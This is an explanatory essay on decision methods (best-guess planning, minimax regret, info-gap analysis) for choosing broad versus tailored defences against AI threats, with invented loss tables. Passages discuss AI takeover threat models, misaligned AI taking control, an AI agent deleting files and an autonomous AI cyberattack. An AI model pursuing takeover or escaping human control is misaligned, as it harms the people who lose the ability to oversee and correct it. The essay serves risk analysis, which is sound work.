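# Choosing between broad and tailored defences against AI threats under deep uncertainty

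## Broad and tailored defences, and why the choice between them is hard

AI can help people do harm by finding exploitable flaws in software, writing fraudulent messages in bulk and perhaps helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI systems can also do damage that nobody intended. Governments, companies and charities that want to limit this harm have to decide how specific their preparations should be. A broad defence reduces harm from many kinds of threat, including some that nobody has forecast. A tailored defence is built against one specified threat and has little effect on others. The tailored defence helps a great deal if the forecast behind it is right, while the broad one usually helps somewhat whatever happens.

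Software has examples of both kinds of defence. Programmers wrote much of the world's older software in C, which leaves them to manage the computer's memory themselves. Their mistakes often let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes by design, so rewriting a C program in Rust is a broad defence that removes most of the resulting flaws, including those nobody has found yet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds a project to translate C programs into Rust. A patch for one class of flaw is a tailored defence, since it fixes that class and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

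Backups are broad too. A hospital that keeps an offline copy of its data can rebuild its systems after criminals encrypt them for ransom, a disk fails, or an AI agent deletes the wrong files. Similarly, filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air work on almost any airborne germ, whereas a vaccine typically protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives.

Large sums depend on the choice. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead" across two programmes, one for AI resilience and one for life sciences and curing disease. Zaremba gives this figure in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the Foundation's own account of its plans, and also mentions more than $130 million in resilience grants then close to completion. (Press reports sometimes credit the whole $25 billion to resilience, as Woollaston (2026)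 does in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*) In biology, the Foundation leans towards broad defences. Zaremba gives priority to those that work against any pathogen, reasoning that AI could help attackers make many different ones. In September 2026, OpenAI itself committed a further $1 billion, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised AI tools, training and technical support for the people who defend essential services from cyberattack.

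### Breadth is a matter of degree

Few real defences are purely broad or purely tailored. Memory-safe code is broader than a single patch, but it does nothing about a stolen password. Backups cover more causes of loss, but they don't help when a thief copies medical records and threatens to publish them. Clean air helps against airborne diseases but does not stop waterborne ones.

Disease surveillance methods also range from tailored to broad. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, contrasts list-based detection with metagenomic sequencing. List-based detection looks for known pathogens, so an attacker could evade it by engineering one that matches nothing on the list. Metagenomic sequencing reads the wide range of genetic material in a wastewater sample or nasal swab, whether or not it comes from a known pathogen. This is about as broad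 as detection gets, but SecureBio still plans to check whether its system consistently misses some classes of virus.

Researchers disagree about how general a defence can be, even in principle. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on how researchers define and measure resilience, holds that resilience should not depend on any specific type of disruption, and that this separates it from risk management. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) holds instead that resilience is always resilience to something, so one must name the threat first.

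In *Threat-agnostic resilience*, the infrastructure researchers Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues lean towards broad defences. They want power grids and water systems to have separable parts, no single centre, spare capacity, varied designs and the ability to reconfigure themselves, because these traits help whatever the threat. They object that hazard-specific plans rely on scenarios written in advance. In Texas in 2021, extreme cold hit gas supply and electricity generation at once. Each depended on the other, and assessments that took one hazard at a time had not covered the combination. But the researchers also concede that no single trait can guarantee resilience to every threat.

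Much of this disagreement goes away if one describes a defence by its effectiveness against each threat separately:

effectiveness against a threat = 1 − (loss with the defence ÷ loss without it)

A defence then has a profile with one number per threat. A tailored defence has one high number and the rest close to zero, while a broad defence has middling numbers across many threats. A perfectly general defence would have the same number for every threat, including those nobody has thought to list, but probably no such defence exists.

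The numbers in a defence's profile are hard to estimate. Nobody can test a defence against an unforeseen threat, so estimates of its effectiveness there have to rely on reasoning about how it works. An air filter traps particles according to their physical properties, which is a decent reason to expect it to trap particles carrying a new virus. The reasoning for "public awareness" is much weaker. Even the estimates for known threats are rough, since Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work in an AI context.

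### Measures that avoid, defend against or remedy harm

Defences also differ in when they act. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five events: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact.

Society can intervene in the first two steps, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by restricting who gets access. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI gets cheaper to build. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The researchers therefore urge more attention to adaptation, their term for steps that reduce the harm from an AI capability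 while taking as given that it exists and who has it.

Adaptation comes in three forms, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages aimed at particular people) in order to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten punishment.
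- Defence takes the attack as given and reduces its chance of success. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy takes the break-in as given and limits what follows. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

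Any of the three can be broad or tailored. Remedies are somewhat more likely to be broad, because many different causes end in the same kind of damage. For example, backup power keeps a hospital running whether hackers or a storm took down the grid. But rerunning an election, another remedy on Bernardi and colleagues' list, is useful against almost nothing except election manipulation.

Planning in this framework starts from a threat model, a description of one particular path from an AI system to harm, and then looks for places to block that path. This favours tailored measures, because a planner who works through threats one at a time tends to notice a broad measure only when it turns up under several of them. Bengio and colleagues address this by adding a cross-cutting row to their table of resilience measures, with entries such as incident response protocols, outside audits and insurance.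 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists preparation for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats alongside the general ability of institutions to recover from disruption. Dividing a budget between the two kinds of measure is harder than listing them, because it requires some view of which threats are coming.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

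If decision-makers had reliable odds for each threat and agreed on how bad each would be, choosing between broad and tailored defences would be largely arithmetic. A fire insurer is more or less in this position of ordinary risk. It cannot tell which houses will burn this year, but it knows from decades of claims roughly how many will and what the damage will cost.

Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the probabilities, the model of how things work, or how to value outcomes. This definition follows *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the subject from RAND, an American policy research institute. For AI threats, experts do not know or cannot agree on any of the three.

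The probabilities of AI threats are hard to estimate. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. They can predict much less well which tasks the model will learn to do, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to resist AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, where earlier models had managed 2%. SecureBio describes a time when AI made cybercrime easier but people still directed each step. A few months later, Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. When attackers' tools change this fast, the frequency of last year's incidents is a poor guide to the probability of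 future ones.

The model of how things work is also in doubt, mainly because failures spread. A power cut can bring down internet connections, which can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI adds new links like this, since many products in different industries rely on the same few AI models, and a defect in one model could surface in every product built on it. No one knows how far a given failure would spread. As for value, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measuring impact in lives lost, economic opportunities lost or damage to national security, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how to weigh these against each other.

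Some AI threats are less uncertain than others. Fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content already happen often enough to leave a record, though Bengio and colleagues describe the systematic data on them as limited. The term "deep uncertainty" fits best for large attacks of a kind that has not happened yet.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They add that targeted measures are hard to design without a clear idea of which risks are most likely or most serious. This is a difficulty for tailored defences, but it does not show that broad ones are good enough, because even if a broad measure reduces the harm from every disaster, the remaining harm may still be disastrous.

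### An invented loss table

A small example quantifies the trade-off. Suppose a government can afford one of three equally priced defences, and exactly one of three threats will then arrive. It has forecasts of threats A and B, but nobody foresaw threat C. The losses are in arbitrary units, and all the numbers are made up.

| Defence | Loss under threat A | Loss under threat B | Loss under threat C (unforeseen) |
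|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Tailored to A | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Tailored to B | 90 | 10 | 90 |

If the loss with no defence would be 100 under each threat, the broad defence is 60% effective against A and B and 50% effective against C. The defence tailored to A is 90% effective against A and 10% effective against anything else. The table includes no defence tailored to C, because nobody can design against a threat they have not thought of. The C column is also the least reliable part of the table, since a real planner would have to guess its values.

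The worst case for a defence is the largest loss in its row, which is 50 for the broad defence and 90 for each tailored one. Finding it requires no probabilities.

Regret is the loss from the option chosen minus the loss from the option that would have been best in the future that arrived. If A arrives, the best choice was the defence tailored to A, with a loss of 10, so a government that bought the broad defence has a regret of 40 − 10 = 30. The same subtraction in every cell of the invented table gives:

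| Defence | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tailored to A | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Tailored to B | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

An option with zero regret can still incur a loss. The broad defence has its greatest loss, 50, under C, but its regret there is zero because neither of the other options would have done better.

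Expected loss does require probabilities. To find it, multiply the loss under each threat by the probability of that threat, and add up the results. Suppose one analyst puts the chances of A, B and C at 70%, 20% and 10%. For the defence tailored to A, the expected loss is

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 90 = 34

The figure is 41 for the broad defence and 74 for the defence tailored to B. By this measure the defence tailored to A ranks first, even though its worst case and largest regret are both much higher than the broad defence's.

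Suppose a second analyst accepts every loss in the table and agrees that A is the most likely threat, but puts the chances at 50%, 40% and 10%. The expected loss of the broad defence is still 41, while that of the defence tailored to A rises to 50 and that of the defence tailored to B falls to 58. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from A to B is therefore enough to give the broad defence the lowest expected loss.

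## The case for preparing for the most likely threat

The first analyst in that example was doing best-guess planning, which means choosing the option with the lowest expected loss under one's best estimate of the probabilities. Planners can do this without much confidence in the estimate. They need only expect that decisions that use it will turn out better, on average, than decisions that ignore it.

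### How sure a planner has to be

The invented loss table gives a break-even point. Let p be the probability of threat A, and split the rest evenly between B and C. The expected losses are then:

Tailored to A: 10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 80p

Broad: 40p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 5p

The tailored defence has a lower expected loss when 90 − 80p is less than 45 − 5p, which happens when p is above 0.6. (The 45 is the average of the broad defence's losses under B and C.) At p = 0.6, both defences have an expected loss of 42. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 18 for the tailored defence and 40.5 for the broad one.

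There is another way to get the same number. If A arrives, the tailored defence saves 30 units compared with the broad one. If A doesn't arrive, it costs an extra 45 on average. In general:

break-even probability = cost of being wrong ÷ (cost of being wrong + gain from being right)

Here the break-even probability is 45 ÷ (45 + 30) = 0.6, which depends entirely on the made-up losses. Suppose threat A were ten times as bad, with each defence still removing the same percentage of the harm. The gain from correctly preparing for A would rise from 30 to 300, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.13. "Prepare for the most likely threat" is therefore slightly misleading, because a best-guess planner prepares for the threat where preparation removes the most expected harm, and that threat can be fairly unlikely.

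### Reasons to concentrate

The most obvious reason to prepare for the most likely threat is that budgets are limited. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the American NIST risk management framework for AI, which notes that organisations have to triage because their resources are finite, and the international risk management standard ISO 31000, which advises them to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Some defences are also useless until they are finished. Half a vaccine programme may protect nobody, so a budget spread over ten threats could leave ten incomplete defences.

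Money also tends to achieve more against a threat that people understand. Beckstead (2013) gives the example of asteroids in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He cites an estimate that the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century is about one in a million. Astronomers knew what to look for and have found the vast majority of the large asteroids near Earth, so people could probably deflect one on a collision course. It is hard to imagine a programme of "general cosmic preparedness" achieving as much.

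A third argument is that buying the defence tailored to A makes a government more accountable, because it commits the government to a forecast that others can challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but "normal" technology, and an "autonomous power" that may escape human control. Each implies different priorities, such as policing fraudulent claims, adapting institutions or securing the most advanced systems. The Federation wants policymakers to state which view they are relying on, what evidence would change their minds, and whether that evidence would come in time. It still recommends policies that hold up across several futures, so it doesn't want them to rely on a single forecast. Accountability is limited for rare events, however. If a threat with a stated probability of 70% doesn't arrive,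 the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the 30% outcome occurred.

Finally, "broad" work may not help against any particular threat. Supporters of a vague project can claim that it has some relevance to every threat, and nobody can easily show that it failed. In the loss table, raising the broad defence's losses from 40, 40 and 50 to 60, 60 and 70 would lower the break-even probability from 0.6 to one third. The objection is stronger against awareness campaigns than against memory-safe code, because engineers can explain exactly which flaws memory-safe code prevents.

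### The dispute within AI safety

People who worry about the long-term effects of AI have argued for more than a decade about whether to concentrate their efforts. Beckstead distinguished between broad attempts to shape the far future, such as better education for talented young people, and targeted ones, such as stopping an asteroid. He treated the two as ends of a spectrum and concluded that no one knew where on it the best opportunities lay. His "broad" category covers almost anything that makes later generations more capable, so it is much wider than defences such as backups and air filters.

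The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects the main arguments. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have excellent long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or defending science from its political and religious enemies might help. The writer Brian Tomasik similarly argues that an altruist in 1800 would have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions were important. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that most of today's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work can achieve much more now than it could in 1500, because people can study the dangerous technologies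 directly.

Ord's reply seems right for AI. Another problem with the historical examples is that they allow centuries for better-informed people to take over. If a threat is only a few years away, the people who face it will know little more than the people planning for it now, and a better education system will come too late.

Paul Christiano thinks one such threat, an AI takeover, may be very close. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his November 2026 lectures in Toronto, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance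 at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

Neither the coin flip nor the 10% reaches 0.6. The comparison is loose, because the invented table assumes that exactly one threat arrives, while a real year could bring several or none. Severity matters more. If takeover is ten times as bad as the alternatives, the break-even probability is 0.13, which the coin flip easily exceeds. At twenty times as bad, it is about 0.07, and the 10% exceeds it too. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people and would end human self-determination in any case, so a factor of twenty does not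 seem excessive. Anyone who accepts his probabilities has a strong reason to concentrate on takeover.

But concentrating on the most likely threat requires an effective defence against it. The defence tailored to A in the table removes 90% of the loss, whereas Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. This weakens the case for concentrating, but most broad defences would do even worse. Backups and clean air are not much use against a system that can outthink the people running them. Christiano thinks AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now" and not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He worries that if China can steal a superintelligence, American companies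 will be unable to slow down even when they see their models going wrong.

Other researchers doubt that the field can pick one threat with enough confidence. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Among the 75 who replied, the median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. If these respondents had each spent a budget on the scenario they thought most likely, they would have chosen different scenarios.

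Three of the five scenarios in the same survey involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median total for those three was 50%. They look like a dominant threat only when grouped together. However, a defence against the whole group has to work in three different situations, which makes it broader and probably harder to build.

The survey dates from August 2020, when AI was far weaker, but newer estimates don't single out one threat either. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. The categories also overlap, so an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under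 two of them. A planner who cares mainly about the very worst outcomes might therefore have a shorter list.

Concentrating on one threat could even make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma: if researchers fail to align a very powerful AI, it may disempower humanity, but if they succeed, whoever controls it gains more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. In the invented table, this would mean that the defence tailored to A makes threat B worse than having no defence. If that defence's loss under B were 150 instead of 90, the break-even probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.71. This is a reason to pair alignment work with limits on who controls the resulting AI, rather than to neglect alignment.

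The philosopher William MacAskill objects to concentration for a different reason. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that humanity could avoid both extinction and takeover and still end up with a future far worse than it might have been. He presents work on this problem as a complement to preventing catastrophe.

### One funder and the whole field

Deciding where the next grant should go is different from deciding how the whole field should divide its effort, and separating the two resolves part of the disagreement. The most likely threat may deserve the most money overall but still be a poor choice for the next grant if other people are already working on it.

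Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this point with a simple model. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work for a world where it comes "later" (20 to 70 years away). Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra unit of work is worth less the more work others will do. Under this assumption:

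value of extra "soon" work ÷ value of extra "later" work = P × N × R

P is the probability of "soon" divided by the probability of "later". N is how relevant today's work would be to "soon" compared with "later", and it favours "soon" because people have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future. R is the total effort that "later" will receive divided by the total for "soon".

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for three factors that determine the value of extra work on the "soon" scenario relative to the "later" one. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. In this model, extra "soon" work was about three times as valuable, even though the median researcher thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, "later" work was about one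 and a half times as valuable. The inputs were also very uncertain. The ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to about 150 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts, each aimed at its own scenario, rather than a single strategy for both.

The logarithmic assumption also implies that, if the threats are equally bad and equally hard to deal with, the field as a whole should divide its money in proportion to their probabilities, much as ISO 31000 advises. A single funder should instead take into account what others already spend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that threat A has a probability of 60% and threat B 40%, and that others spend $80 million on A and $20 million on B. The next dollar does about 2.7 times as much good on B, so a funder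 with up to $33 million should spend it all on B, even though A is more likely.

Ord argues similarly that the next dollar should go to targeted work because broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much funding. This is persuasive if "broad" includes the world's schools and scientific institutions. It is less persuasive for a measure such as cleaning indoor air to stop pandemics, which has broad effects but could easily be underfunded.

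Large funders face a further complication, because their own spending can use up the best opportunities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), discussed this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). The term means putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible sets of beliefs about how to do the most good. Karnofsky began with the case against it. If one worldview might be 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right could justify giving it everything.

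Karnofsky's main reply relies on diminishing returns. For causes such as risks from advanced AI, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten causes is five times as good as each of the others, giving each cause one unit of money achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten units to the best cause achieves only 2 × 5 = 10. Under these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better. The OpenAI Foundation, with its planned $25 billion, is large enough for the argument to apply.

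### When the confident forecast is wrong

Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone in 2015 agreed AI was much more likely to come later than soon. His "soon" period runs until 2035, and Christiano already sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If the field had prepared only for the later scenario because it seemed likelier, it would have very little useful work to draw on today. Cotton-Barratt also saw that people might make this mistake because few want to spend twenty years on a scenario that will probably look silly in hindsight.

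Events have surprised governments in the same way. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that before the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush's administration planned to reduce America's commitments abroad. Barack Obama was trying to pull out of the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back in, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for their most challenging consequences. Chorev and Predd picked these cases because the plans failed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts go wrong.

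In the invented table, a wrong forecast leaves the planner with a loss of 90, where the broad defence would have left 40 or 50. A best-guess planner can reply that one bad outcome doesn't make it a bad decision. Someone who gives A an 80% chance expects a loss of 26 from the tailored defence and 41 from the broad one, and knows that the tailored defence will fail one time in five. Overconfidence is a more serious problem, because if threats that the planner rates at 80% arrive only half the time, the average loss is 50 with tailored defences and 42.5 with broad ones. If they arrive 65% of the time, tailoring is still better, so a forecast can be somewhat overconfident and still lead to the right decision.

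Appealing to averages works best for someone who makes many such decisions and can survive the failures. Karnofsky argues that a philanthropist can accept the risk of achieving nothing because failure brings nothing comparable to bankruptcy. A government that prepares for the wrong pandemic and leaves its population exposed is in a worse position. A best-guess planner would account for this by putting larger numbers in the table. If the 90s in the row for the defence tailored to A became 180s, the break-even probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.82. The planner would still need to estimate the probability of A to compare with that threshold, and if every funder takes the estimate from the same mistaken forecast, nobody will have prepared for B or C.

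## The case for limiting regret: minimax regret and info-gap analysis

Minimax regret does not use the forecast. The planner works out the largest regret each option could produce and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented loss table, the largest regret is 30 for the broad defence and 80 for either tailored one, so the planner chooses the broad defence. Whichever of the three threats arrives, no other purchase would have left the government more than 30 units better off.

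Part of the appeal of limiting regret is political. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?* that the RAND researchers who developed robust decision making wanted strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". A minister who has to explain a disaster afterwards might well want the same.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities even when the planner has good ones. If threat A has a 95% chance and the rest is split evenly between B and C, the expected loss is 14 for the defence tailored to A and about 40 for the broad one, but the rule still chooses the broad defence. It is therefore a poor rule for decisions like fire insurance, where the probabilities are well known, and is plausible only where nobody can defend a number like 95%.

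### Regret and the worst case

An older rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, also needs no probabilities. Under this rule, a cautious person should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, describes this as assuming that nature always picks the worst state for the chosen option. That assumption suits a human attacker better than a storm. In the invented table, Wald's rule and minimax regret both favour the broad defence, whose worst loss is 50, compared with 90 for each tailored defence.

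The worst-case rule and minimax regret can favour different defences when one future is terrible under every option. Suppose threat C would leave a loss of 95 after the broad defence and 90 after either tailored one. The worst-case rule now favours a tailored defence because its loss is 5 units lower in a future where the choice hardly matters. Minimax regret still favours the broad defence, because the largest regrets are still 30 for the broad defence and 80 for the tailored ones. An AI takeover that no affordable defence would do much to prevent could have this effect in a real analysis.

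A puzzle from Sniedovich shows how cautious Wald's rule can be. You may open only one of four envelopes, each marked with the amounts it might contain. The third contains either $201 or $202. The second might contain only $2, but its other possible amounts run from about $100,000 to $500 million. Under Wald's rule, you would open the third envelope, because it guarantees at least $201. Under minimax regret, you would open the second, because the most you could miss is $784 (the first envelope might hold $786), whereas opening the third could mean missing almost $500 million.

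### When the list of options changes the answer

Regret compares an option with the best alternative, so it depends on which alternatives exist. Adding an option that nobody chooses can therefore reverse the ranking of the others.

This can't happen to the broad defence in the original table. New options can only raise regrets, so each tailored defence's largest regret will stay at 80 or more, while the broad defence's can never exceed its largest loss, 50. But take the weaker broad defence from the previous section, with losses of 60, 60 and 70, and suppose at first that nobody has designed a defence against B. The numbers are again invented:

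| Defence | Largest regret without a defence tailored to B | Largest regret with one available |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (weaker version) | 50 | 50 |
| Tailored to A | 30 | 80 |
| Tailored to B | – | 80 |

At first, minimax regret favours the defence tailored to A. When a company offers a defence tailored to B, the rule favours the broad defence instead, even though the government doesn't buy the new one. If the company withdraws the offer, the rule again favours the defence tailored to A.

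A supporter of the rule could say that this makes sense, because failing to prevent most of the harm from B is a mistake only if a good defence exists. But Mogensen and Thorstad don't find regret convincing as a standard for catastrophes. They argue that if runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that it had been unavoidable. They prefer a fixed limit on acceptable harm, which doesn't change with the available options.

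The list of threats matters as much as the list of options. Suppose an official adds a far-fetched threat D to the original table, along with a defence tailored to it. The new defence leaves a loss of 10 under D and 100 under every other threat, and the other three defences leave a loss of 100 under D. All four options now have a largest regret of 90, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. Removing D because it is far-fetched would require a judgement about probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

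### A test on climate policy

Climate economists have enough published models to calculate regrets on a large scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) studied integrated assessment models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They built 100 model structures from every combination of five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

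For each structure, the researchers calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best on average if that structure were correct. They then tested each of the 100 resulting policies in each of the 100 possible futures, producing a regret table with 10,000 cells.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the possible futures. Across all policies and futures, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C at worst.

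This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Cutting emissions too fast wastes some money, but the harm from cutting too slowly can be ruinous if warming turns out to slow economic growth permanently.

Rennels and colleagues contrast this policy with one that gives all 100 structures equal probability and maximises average welfare. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They attribute the gap to the difference between averaging and avoiding regret, but another of their results casts doubt on this. When they ranked the 100 candidate policies by average regret, the winner again reached zero in 2050. With equal weights, average regret and average welfare rank policies in the same order, because the best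 achievable result in each future doesn't depend on the policy being judged. Maximising average welfare across the 100 candidates would therefore also select a policy that reaches zero in 2050. The slower policy was not one of the 100, since the researchers optimised it separately. Much of the gap seems to come from how they generated the policies, and less from the choice between averaging and avoiding regret.

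The result also depends on which futures are included. The highest regrets come mostly from futures in which warming does lasting damage to growth, as one of the five damage estimates assumes. The two cost estimates vary much less. Both come from the same model and differ in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits. Rennels and colleagues say they could find few other cost models that fitted their framework. Including a future in which emission cuts proved extremely expensive would have raised the regret of cutting fast, and might have changed which policy ranked best.

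The asymmetry is more persuasive than the exact date, and planners can look for a similar one in AI threats by asking which mistake would be worse. In the invented table, the worse mistake is buying the wrong tailored defence. But AI threats have no comparable stock of published models, so a real regret table for them would contain far more guesswork.

### Info-gap analysis, step by step

Info-gap analysis starts from the planner's best estimate, which minimax regret does not use, and measures how wrong that estimate can be before an option misses a stated requirement. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method. He explains on the blog Integration and Implementation Insights (2019) that the name refers to the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

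The analysis has four steps, which the invented loss table can illustrate:

1. Start with a best estimate. Suppose the planner gives threat A a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly between B and C.
2. Let the estimate be wrong by up to some amount h. If h is 0.1, the probability of A could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. If h is 0.3, it could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The planner doesn't claim to know how large h really is.
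3. State a requirement, such as an expected loss of no more than 44.
4. For each option, find the largest h at which it still meets the requirement everywhere in the range. This number is the option's robustness.

Both defences do worse as A becomes less likely, so the worst point in the range is always 0.8 − h. The expected losses there are:

Tailored to A: 90 − 80(0.8 − h) = 26 + 80h

Broad: 45 − 5(0.8 − h) = 41 + 5h

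If L is the largest acceptable expected loss, setting each expression equal to L gives the robustness:

Tailored to A: (L − 26) ÷ 80

Broad: (L − 41) ÷ 5

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Error tolerated by the defence tailored to A | Error tolerated by the broad defence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | Misses the requirement even if the estimate is right |
| 40 | 0.175 | Misses the requirement even if the estimate is right |
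| 42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 44 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.30 | Any error |

The broad defence tolerates more error than the tailored one when the acceptable expected loss is above 42, and less when it is below 42. The crossing point corresponds to the break-even probability from the previous section. An error of 0.2 lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.6, where both defences have an expected loss of 42.

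A best-guess planner with the same estimate would choose the tailored defence, since its expected loss is 26 and the broad defence's is 41. An info-gap planner who can accept a loss of 44 would choose the broad defence, because it stays within that limit even if the true probability of A is only 0.2. A planner who can accept a loss of no more than 35 has to choose the tailored defence and rely on the forecast, because the broad defence never keeps the loss that low. Minimax regret can't distinguish between these last two planners, because it doesn't take into account how much loss each can bear.

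### Ben-Haim's argument

Ben-Haim (2024), in *Info-Gap Theory*, presents the method as a way to resolve an "innovation dilemma". A new policy is expected to work better than the standard one, but it is less well understood, so it could also do much worse than expected. A tailored defence poses a similar dilemma when its advantage depends on a doubtful forecast.

Slides from the Technion (2016) apply this to how quickly a system recovers after a failure. The innovative design has a shorter predicted recovery time, but its performance is more uncertain. Under info-gap analysis, the innovative design is the better choice when the system has to recover fast, and the established design is better when a slower recovery is acceptable. The slides also stress that a predicted outcome has no robustness. In the invented table, a planner who sets the tailored defence's predicted loss of 26 as the target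 will miss it if the probability of A is even slightly below 0.8.

Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that robust decisions are sometimes good bets, even though the method uses no probabilities. The invented example is one such case. With a requirement of 44, the broad defence succeeds whenever the probability of A is at least 0.2, while the tailored defence succeeds only when that probability is at least 0.575. The broad defence is therefore at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever one believes about the true probability.

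### The objection that info-gap stays close to a doubtful estimate

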